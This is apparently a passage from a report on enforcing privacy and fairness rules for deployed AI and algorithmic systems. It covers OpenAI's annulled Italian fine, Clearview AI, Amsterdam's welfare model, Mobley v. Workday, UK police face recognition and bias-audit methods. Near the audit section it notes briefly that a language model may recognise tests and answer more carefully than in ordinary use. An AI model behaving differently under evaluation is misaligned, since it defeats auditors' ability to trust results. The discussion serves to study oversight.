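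Software can help enforce some privacy rules but not others. On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users could see the titles of other people's conversations, which OpenAI traced to a bug in open-source software. The rule that users may see only their own conversations is exact, so engineers can write automated tests for it, though a test must reproduce the unusual conditions in which a bug appears. Software can also track the deadline for reporting a breach. It can check users' ages, but it makes mistakes, so someone has to decide how many children may get through and how many adults must show identification. Scanning the data cannot determine whether a company may train a model on millions of people's data without asking them, because that depends on how a regulator weighs the company's interests against theirs.

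The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), Rome's civil court, annulled the fine on 18 March 2026 without deciding whether OpenAI had broken any of these rules. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company with a main office in the EU answers mainly to that country's regulator. Ireland's regulator took on this role for OpenAI in February 2024, while the Garante's case was still pending. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that were already complete by then. The court held that only a final decision fixes which authority is responsible, so the case should have gone to Dublin. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* notes that other European authorities had already sent their files there.

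The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the fine as the only final decision under the GDPR about the period when generative AI reached the public. In March the Garante had not yet decided whether to appeal. Its temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 had achieved more. Within weeks, OpenAI published a privacy notice, let users opt out of having their conversations used for training, and introduced age checks.

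### Conversations in search results

In the summer of 2025, journalists found thousands of ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results, some of them about users' health or relationships. The users had created a link to share a conversation and ticked a box that made it discoverable, but many apparently hadn't understood what that meant. After the press reports, OpenAI removed the option and acknowledged that it had made accidental sharing too easy. No regulator had ordered the change, so there was no decision to appeal. A few weeks later, Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Pressing Grok's share button was enough to publish a conversation.

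A filter could have scanned each conversation for names and phone numbers before publication. It would have missed many of the worst cases, since a woman who describes her illness, her job and her small town may be identifiable to her neighbours without giving her name. Marking every shared page so that search engines leave it out would have been much simpler and worked better. Someone who sends a link to a friend has chosen a recipient, and under contextual integrity a search engine breaks the norms of that exchange by showing the page to everybody. Engineers can enforce those norms with one fixed setting, without software that understands the conversation.

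### One filter and four Canadian regulators

In May 2026 the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and the privacy regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published the results of their *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. The investigation covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the inquiry began in 2023. The regulators found that OpenAI had collected far more personal information than it needed, including details about health, political views and children, without valid consent. They also found that it had not warned users clearly enough about inaccurate answers and had given some people no effective way to see, correct or delete their data.

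OpenAI has since retired those models. It now uses a filter to mask names, phone numbers and other personal details in public web pages and licensed datasets before training. The filter is the clearest example in these cases of an automated check that addresses a violation directly, and the regulators agreed that it significantly reduces the private information in the training data.

The regulators disagreed about whether the complaint was resolved. The federal commissioner, who can only make recommendations, considered it conditionally resolved because of the filter and OpenAI's other changes and promises. The regulators in Alberta and British Columbia acknowledged the same improvements but left the complaint unresolved, because their laws set different conditions for consent, which they believe models built on scraped data don't meet. Quebec's regulator accepted the changes on some points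 but not on consent. The investigation ended in findings and commitments, and OpenAI had no fine to contest.

A better filter could remove more names from the data, and an engineer could measure how well it did so, but it wouldn't settle this disagreement because filtering doesn't obtain permission from the people whose pages OpenAI copied. To write a rule that software could satisfy, a legislature would have to replace consent with something measurable, such as a maximum rate of missed identifiers. Compliance would then be easier to check, but people would lose the right to refuse.

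### Clearview AI's photographs

Clearview AI, an American company, sells a search engine for faces. Its crawlers copy photographs from public websites, according to the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), and customers such as foreign police forces can upload a picture to identify the person in it. In May 2022 the UK's Information Commissioner fined the company £7.5 million for collecting images of UK residents without their knowledge.

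An automated check could have caught Clearview's collection of faces on the first day, since this is easy to detect in a program designed to do it. A rule against processing a face without recorded consent would have blocked practically the whole database. But Clearview had no reason to install such a rule, because the collection was its product. Websites can try to detect and block crawlers, but they can't recall photographs that a crawler has already copied.

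The litigation since then has been about whether British law applies to the company. A lower tribunal decided in 2023 that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction, but the Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025 (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025). It held that Clearview's work is related to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK, and that serving foreign governments doesn't exempt a private company from the law. It sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether the fine was justified, but Clearview got permission to appeal.

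The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026, but more than four years after the British fine, no court has yet decided whether Clearview must pay it. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, reports the company's grounds as described by its opponent, the charity Privacy International. They include whether Clearview itself monitors anyone or only its customers do, and whether work for foreign states falls outside the UK's version of the GDPR. The company also faces claims in the United States, where a federal appeals court threw out its settlement with people whose photographs it had used. According to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*, the court objected that nobody representing the nationwide group had agreed to the deal, and called its benefits for that group "meager".

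## What happened when fairness rules met deployed systems

Unlike Clearview, which had a business reason to ignore the rules, the city of Amsterdam set out in 2019 to build welfare software that would treat people fairly. The city consulted outside experts, tested for bias, corrected the bias it found and tried the system on real applicants, but then abandoned the project.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

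The city designed Smart Check to replace caseworkers in deciding which welfare applications to send to an investigator. Investigators can demand bank records and visit people's homes unannounced, so being wrongly flagged harms applicants even if they eventually get the money. The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age.

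Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined the model with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city handed over its code and ran the journalists' tests on personal data that it could not legally share. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
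|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 35% | 53% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those with nothing to investigate | 26% | 44% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 40% | 33% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose the second measure, which it called the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups.

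That choice can hide a difference in how the model treats the two groups. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones deserved investigation. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of all applications in each group, it would have passed the city's test. But among applicants with nothing to investigate, the risk of being flagged would have been 28% for Dutch applicants and 37% for non-Dutch ones.

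The city tried the model on about a year of recent applications, and staff rechecked the flagged ones with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review article republished by the Pulitzer Center. Unusually, the city also measured its caseworkers' bias, which ran in the other direction, against women and Dutch nationals.

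To correct the model, the team reweighted the training data, the first of the three methods in the second section. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had deserved investigation and more weight to those whose applications had not. It did the reverse for Western applicants. The gap in false positive shares between the two groups almost disappeared. But the gap in the last row of the table grew, and so did a gap the city had not checked, between full-time parents and other applicants. A more accurate model could have avoided some of these trade-offs between metrics, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in calling them mathematically guaranteed.

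For a few months in 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at identifying those who warranted it.

The extra flags probably arose because the city had set the cut-off too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The city could easily have raised the cut-off. Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain.

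Some of the gap between men and women may have been chance. If a pilot with 800 men and 800 women wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, the gap would be about 22%, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about 15% of the time. A pilot of this size also could not show that the model was fair. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. He and others wanted about another year of testing, but in November 2023 the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project, which had cost roughly €500,000.

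Of the four enforcement tasks, the city measured well and was willing to switch the system off. Its correction failed because a repair that worked on old applications did not work on new ones. Its specification was also disputed. In March 2022, a council of welfare recipients and advocates had told the city to drop the experiment, arguing that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Meeting a fairness metric would not resolve that objection. Caseworkers now handle the applications again, and the city has measured their bias but not corrected it.

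### The childcare benefits scandal

Amsterdam was careful partly because of what the Dutch national government had done. In the childcare benefits scandal described earlier, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax administration had broken the law and discriminated by using applicants' nationality as an indicator in software that picked out risky applications. It fined the administration €2.75 million in December 2021.

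The law already prohibited this use of nationality, so the specification was not the problem here. An inspector could have found the violation by reading the list of the model's inputs, without calculating any metric, but nobody with the power to stop the system did so in time.

Rotterdam's welfare model scored people partly on their clothing and their fluency in Dutch, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. France's social security agency also confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

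### Mobley v. Workday

Welfare offices build or commission their own models, but most employers buy hiring software from a vendor, so it may be unclear who is responsible if the software discriminates. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many American employers use to screen applicants. He alleges that the software discriminated against him and others by race, age and disability.

No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminated. As Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the rulings so far concern which claims may go ahead, and at that stage a judge asks whether the plaintiff would have a case if everything in the complaint were true.

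Workday was not the employer that turned Mobley down. His lawyers argue that employers handed over to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates, which makes the company their agent. The judge found this plausible, largely because of how much the software allegedly decides on its own, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*. The main rulings since then are these:

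- **May 2025:** The judge provisionally allowed a collective action, which lets other applicants join the case (Akin Gump's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* (2025)).
- **March 2026:** She held that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. She dismissed some California claims and one woman's disability claim, but let the plaintiffs try again (HR Dive).
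- **June 2026:** She allowed the rewritten California and disability claims. She dismissed one plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans and struck out a theory about Workday's hiring of its own staff, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission.
- **July 2026:** She refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age claims (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

The June ruling matters most for vendors. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the judge held that a vendor is directly responsible for its own part in screening. She rejected Workday's argument that its liability as an agent under California law must depend on whether its customers were liable. She also rejected the argument that California's law could not protect applicants outside the state, since Workday allegedly ran the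 screening from its California headquarters.

The still unproven disability claim in that ruling concerns proxies for health. A plaintiff who has asthma and has survived cancer alleges that the software can infer poor health from work gaps such as medical leave and reject people for it.

Workday denies that it discriminates and has said publicly that its customers make the hiring decisions. In court it has mostly disputed which laws apply to it. If the case reaches a trial, the evidence will have to show what the software did to each group and how much employers relied on it.

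Holding vendors liable could make disparities easier to measure, as well as improving accountability. Suppose 100 employers use the same screener, and each receives 50 applications from people over 40 and 50 from younger people. If the screener advances 5 of the younger applicants and 3 of the older ones at each firm, no single employer has enough data to rule out chance. Across all 100 firms, the vendor sees 500 of 5,000 younger applicants advance and 300 of 5,000 older ones, a difference far too large to be chance. A law that holds only employers liable leaves the checking to firms that individually have too little data to do it well.

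### Face recognition in British policing

British police have better measurements than Amsterdam had but made less use of them. Officers can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, often a still from a security camera, with about 19 million custody photographs. The software lists the most similar faces that score above a chosen threshold. A wrong match can cast suspicion on someone whose photograph the police hold.

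The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, commissioned an independent test of Cognitec's facial recognition software. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports 3,513 searches for people who were in a database of about 180,000 images, and 3,914 searches for people who were not. In the second set of searches, anyone the software returns is the wrong person.

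| | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right person found, all groups | 92% | 99% | 99.8% |
| Stranger returned: white men | 0% | 0.0% | 8% |
| Stranger returned: white women | 0% | 0.1% | 15% |
| Stranger returned: Black men | 0% | 0.4% | 27% |
| Stranger returned: Asian men | 0% | 5.3% | 39% |
| Stranger returned: Asian women | 0% | 3.0% | 48% |
| Stranger returned: Black women | 0% | 9.9% | 72% |

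At a threshold of 0.9 the false matches disappear, but the software finds only 98% of the Asian people, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people in the database. It would still fail equalised odds because these rates differ, though missed matches do less harm to the people in the photographs than false ones.

The laboratory also estimated who would appear as the top wrong match if police searched for people from each group in proportion to its arrests. Black women account for about 1% of arrests in the data it used, but at a threshold of 0.7 they would be 9% of the wrong matches. White men account for 69% of arrests and would be 29% of the wrong matches.

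Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Their national council ordered a higher threshold, which the council said significantly reduced the bias. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report from internal documents that the council reversed the order a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

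The lost matches could have been useful leads or strangers. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lowered the correct-match rate by only seven percentage points, which suggests that many of the police's lost matches were wrong. But the test used mostly good photographs, and a blurred still may score poorly even against the right person. Police could find out by recording whether each match turned out to be correct, but inspectors have since found that officers don't always log even the searches themselves, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026).

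The Home Office and the police council refused to tell the journalists which threshold forces now use. However, the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) puts the rate of correct matches at the operational setting above 99%, which in the laboratory's results means a threshold of about 0.8 or lower. The real database is about a hundred times larger than the test database, so each search has far more chances to return the wrong person, and even a threshold of 0.9 might not eliminate false matches in practice.

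In its defence, the Home Office says that a trained user and an investigating officer must both review every match, and that officers must seek other evidence before they act. It also asked for an inspection and bought a new algorithm that it says can run without significant differences between groups. The police reissued their training and guidance. Cognitec points out that police were using an old version of its product and says later versions are much less biased, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

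In November 2026, UK police inspectors reported that some investigators using retrospective facial recognition did not know that a match was only a lead, and that officers relied on a match too heavily in a small number of cases, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). This weakens the Home Office's main safeguard. Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one face. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people they had questioned by mistake.

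Verification also failed. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only days before the test results came out, despite regular contact with the Home Office. It called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The government has since promised an independent watchdog for police use of such technology (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

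Essex Police chose to pause its live face recognition, which scans people as they pass a camera, after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

### What a failure rate would require

Four cases can show how enforcement fails but not how often. Journalists look for scandals, plaintiffs sue over harm, and collections such as the AI Incident Database, which lists the British police software as *Incident 1305*, record failures. A lender that replaces a biased model has little reason to publicize the change. Even the hospital software described earlier, where a new prediction target greatly reduced bias in tests, is known mainly because outsiders had exposed the original fault.

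To estimate a failure rate, researchers would need a complete list of systems in use, including those nobody has complained about. They would draw a random sample and decide in advance what counts as a failure, such as a difference between groups in wrongful flags that exceeds a set size and that chance can't explain. Then they would test each system on live cases, because Smart Check looked fair until its pilot. If 20 of 100 sampled systems failed, the true rate would probably lie between 13% and 29%. They should also measure bias in the decisions of the people each system replaced, as Amsterdam did, since a biased model may still be an improvement.

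Public registers could provide a list of deployed systems. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register describes each algorithm's purpose, data and status, including those no longer in use, but these descriptions can't adequately replace results. The entry for Smart Check, titled *Researchworthiness*, correctly marks the system as out of use. Yet almost two years after the city stopped the project, the entry still described the model as better than staff at choosing which applications to investigate, and as treating groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics.

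## Whether outsiders can verify that a system complies

Amsterdam wrote its own register entry for Smart Check, and readers could not test its claims. A fairness audit can provide an independent check, because someone who did not build the system tests it against a fairness metric. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) distinguishes auditors by their ties to the company. An internal auditor works there, and an external auditor is an independent firm that the company hires. A third-party auditor, such as a regulator or a newsroom, has no contract with the company. It therefore has the least reason to please the company, though its access is often the most limited.

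### What each kind of access can show

An auditor of the loan tool might send it invented applications, study the lender's records of real decisions, or inspect the model and the files its developers kept.

Invented applications help isolate causes, as in the paired tests of CVs. Cen and Alur call the ability to send a system such queries black-box access, and think every auditor should have at least this. It exposes no trade secrets, works on any type of model and allows tests before a system goes into use. The results can also be attributed to the software, whereas decision records mix its effects with those of loan officers who overrule it.

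But invented applications can't show how the lender treats its actual customers. The tool's false positive rates of 20% and 5% depend on who applies and who would repay. Decision records cover real applicants, but they include repayment outcomes only for people who got loans.

Auditors can learn other things from the developers' files, such as which outcome the developers chose to predict and whether they looked for a less discriminatory model. Cen and Alur acknowledge that auditors can't learn about a developer's intentions or working practices by querying the system. They still doubt that auditors usually need to see the whole training process, because an audit method meant for many systems can't be tailored to each one.

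### How many people an audit needs

Suppose a hiring tool selects 20% of one group and 15% of another. An auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap, and accepts a 5% risk of reporting a gap where none exists. The number of people she needs in each group is about

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

where p and q are the two selection rates, and 7.85 follows from the 80% and the 5%.

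| Selection rates | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 200 |
| 20% and 15% | 900 |
| 20% and 18% | 6,000 |
| 20% and 19% | 24,600 |

Small minorities make this harder. If the group with the 15% rate makes up only 5% of applicants, the auditor can compare it with everyone else, but she still needs about 430 of its members. To get that many, she needs about 8,500 applicants in total, more than many employers get in a year.

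An audit with too few people will usually miss a real gap in selection rates. With 200 people in each group, it would detect a gap between 20% and 15% only about a quarter of the time. Whether the employer then passes depends on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur compare the starting assumption of a statistical test to a legal presumption. A small sample favours the employer if the law presumes that the tool is fair, but counts against the employer if it has to prove fairness. An employer that selected exactly 20% of both groups would need about 800 people in each to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that one group's rate was less than five percentage points below the other's.

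*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting a range of plausible values for the gap instead of a pass or a fail. A regulator could then find a violation only if the whole range were above the regulator's limit. Like the tests Ferrara proposes, such a range shows when an audit was too small to be conclusive.

### Auditing a language model with fewer queries

Outside auditors often pay for each query, and providers may limit how many they can send. Hartmann and colleagues built a method for choosing the most informative queries. It compares how well a model ranks cases in two groups, measured by how often the model scores an actual positive case higher than a negative one.

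The auditor starts with a large pool of texts for which she knows the right answers and the groups concerned. She sends a few to the model and records its scores. She then trains two small stand-in models that roughly reproduce those scores, one with the largest possible gap between the groups and the other with the smallest. The true gap should lie between the two. Next, she queries the model on the texts where the stand-ins disagree most, retrains the stand-ins, and repeats until the range is narrow enough.

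The first test used a toxic-comment detector that the researchers had deliberately biased, with a gap of about 0.14. Their method needed 144 queries to bring its average error below 0.02, compared with 5,956 for random sampling balanced across groups. In the second test, GPT-4.1-mini predicted people's occupations from short biographies, and the researchers compared its rankings for men and women. The method needed 340 queries, compared with 1,748 for balanced sampling.

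The second test is closer to real auditing, but its result is less impressive. The true gaps were only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could be as large as the gap. The calculated range also contained the true gap less reliably than in the first test, because the small stand-ins worked very differently from GPT-4.1-mini. Hartmann and colleagues concede that repeatedly training the stand-ins takes more computing power than many charities and newsrooms have. Someone also has to collect and label the pool of texts, which may cost more than the queries.

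### Pooling audits when some auditors are dishonest

A single hospital or employer may have too few suitable cases to audit a model, and privacy law may stop several of them from sharing their files, but they can still share totals. Each one queries the model with its own cases and reports, for each of two groups, how many cases it tested and how many got a positive decision. Adding up these totals gives the same demographic parity figure as a single audit of all the cases.

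One of the auditors may secretly work for the provider and report invented totals. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) designed a defence against this in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*. The audit runs in rounds, and each honest auditor compares every other auditor's new figures with those that auditor reported earlier, giving less weight to figures that don't fit. A batch three standard deviations from what the earlier rounds predict gets one sixteenth of its normal weight. An honest auditor with unusual patients keeps its influence because its patients are unusual in the same way every round. Taking the median of the auditors' results would largely ignore that auditor.

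The researchers tested this with 20 honest auditors and between 1 and 19 dishonest ones, using a Llama model that guessed occupations. A model passed if the gap between men and women appeared to be at most five percentage points, and all three cases should have failed.

| True gap | Passed, no defence | Passed, using the median | Passed, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 points | 95% | 5% | 0% |
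| 15 points | 97% | 46% | 0% |
| 6 points | 100% | 20% | 9% |

The results are strong against the kind of dishonesty the researchers simulated. But every model in the experiment was unfair, so the figures don't show how often a fair model would wrongly fail. The method also assumes that dishonest auditors don't cooperate, that the honest auditors' cases together represent the population, and that the provider gives auditors the same answers as everyone else. Demographic parity is also a weak metric here, because the 27-point gap is in how often the model labels men and women in health care as nurses, regardless of how many of them really are.

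### Why a system can pass and still not comply

A provider has an interest in the result, so it may present a fairer system to the auditor than to the public. For example, it could supply a favourable selection of records or treat the auditor's queries differently from a customer's. Biswas and colleagues therefore disregard anything a provider says about its own system and rely only on answers the auditors collected.

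Passing an audit is also weak evidence of compliance, even when the provider is honest, if the people in the test differ from those the system will be used on. If every applicant in a test of the loan tool had a 5% risk of default, the tool would approve all of them in both groups and show no disparity.

The system or its use may also change after the audit. A developer may release a new version, an employer may raise its cut-off, or people may start asking a chatbot questions that nobody tested. Dussert uses the term "compliance fiction" for the belief that a system stays compliant because it once passed an audit.

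A language model may detect that it is being tested and answer more carefully than in ordinary use. Many bias tests use stock sentences that vary only the group mentioned, and Hartmann and colleagues criticise such tests for not resembling real use closely. Cases drawn from real work, like those in the pooled audit, should be harder for a provider or model to recognise as tests, but an auditor can't be sure of this.

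Even an audit without these faults tests a system only on the metrics it uses, and no finite list of metrics can show that a system is fair in every respect.

### New York City's Local Law 144

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The law, Local Law 144, applies to employers whose software substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. Each year these employers must have an independent auditor test the tool and must post a summary on their websites. They must also tell candidates that they use it.

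The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two. For tools that give scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor then divides each rate by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio, the figure used in the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool selects women half as often as men complies with it by publishing that result, though the employer may be breaking other laws.

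For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for audit reports and notices to candidates from 391 employers in late 2023. They spent up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined job seeker might, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit report.

These low numbers don't prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use such software, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs is covered. The law covers the software only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. An outsider can count the employers that comply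 but can't tell which of the rest are breaking the law, which the paper calls "null compliance". The sample also came largely from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or shops.

The published results were suspiciously good, with more than 95% of 386 impact ratios above 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a related study said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer has a reason to withhold a poor result, because the fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case.

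For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. Of these, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier figure because each audit reports many ratios, and the 53% includes any audit with even one low ratio.

The larger problem was that the audits did not always measure how a tool treated the employer's own applicants. The law lets auditors use "test data" when an employer has too little data of its own, and 16% of the reports did so. In at least one case, the auditor had a program generate random scores for imaginary applicants. With random scores, about half of every group will score above the median, regardless of what the real tool does. Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that includes few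 or none of its own applicants.

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and there are 50 more applicants whose sex nobody recorded. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, it selected 45 of 150 women and the ratio is 0.6. If it selected them all, the ratio is 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, and in the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If the applicants with missing data were split among the groups in the same proportions as the rest, the figure falls to 28%, which is still far too high for a published ratio of 0.9 to be reassuring.

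Enforcement did not make up for these weaknesses. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, as the EEOC mostly does. In a review published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. When they made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department.

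The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better training and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has since gained a larger budget, more staff and a research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. More inspectors could catch missing or defective reports, but they could not fail a tool for being unfair, because this law sets no standard of fairness.

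### Access to decision records

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file every audit with the enforcement agency, which would publish them in one place with the tool's version and the dates of the data. A legislature could go further and give the agency the underlying decision records. Its staff could then recalculate the ratios using only the employer's own applicants and see how many had no recorded race or sex.

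The agency would still depend on the employer for complete and accurate records. It could test the records by contacting applicants at random and comparing the decisions they received with those in the file. If 2% of the records were wrong, a check of 150 applicants would find at least one error 95% of the time. To check for applicants the employer had left out of the file, the agency would need to get their names from another source. Even accurate records don't show whether rejected applicants would have done the job well.

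### Continuous monitoring

A regulator can require companies to keep measuring after release, which deals with updates better than a yearly audit does. But small samples limit how quickly monitoring can detect a change. The invented lender gets 1,000 applications a year from each group, so if an update led to approval rates of 20% for one group and 15% for the other, the lender would need most of a year's decisions to detect the gap reliably. Checking more often also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each check has a 5% chance of one, twelve monthly checks of a fair tool have a 46% chance of producing at least one.

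For chatbots, the volume of answers is rarely the problem, but someone has to assess them. Dussert's system has several AI judges score each answer against legal criteria and automatically withdraws a model whose score falls below a set minimum. If the judges disagree, a person decides. Referring disagreements to a person is sensible, but Dussert has not yet tested whether disagreement identifies the doubtful cases. The system would also miss any violation that all the judges overlook, and AI judges often make the same mistakes. A company that monitors itself may not report honestly, so an outsider has to check the monitoring as well.

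### Proof that the audited model is the one in use

Cryptography can guard against a company showing the auditor one model and using another. At the audit, the company publishes a fingerprint of the model, a short code calculated from its parameters. In practice, any change to the parameters produces a different code. The fingerprint can show that two files are the same but not which file is making the decisions, so the company also attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each decision. This is a mathematical demonstration that the model with that fingerprint produced the given output from the given input. Anyone can verify the proof without seeing the model, so the company keeps its trade secrets.

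Producing such proofs takes far more computing than making the decisions, which is a serious obstacle for large language models. An alternative that takes less computing is for the company to deposit a copy of the audited model with a third party. An inspector then picks real decisions at random, runs the same inputs through the copy and compares the answers. This requires trust in the third party and accurate records of the inputs. If the model involves chance, the company would also have to record its random choices so that the inspector can reproduce the answers.

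Some researchers have designed cryptographic proofs of fairness, which would replace an auditor's queries. Such a proof establishes that someone did a calculation correctly on certain data. It doesn't establish that the data are true, as Biswas and colleagues point out about a related system for joint audits. A company could prove that its tool satisfies equalised odds on a file of applicants who are unlike the people the tool will assess.

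A proof of identity also covers only the model. The lender could prove that the audited tool scored every application using the true inputs, while its loan officers overrode the score to approve flagged applicants from group B but not those from group A.
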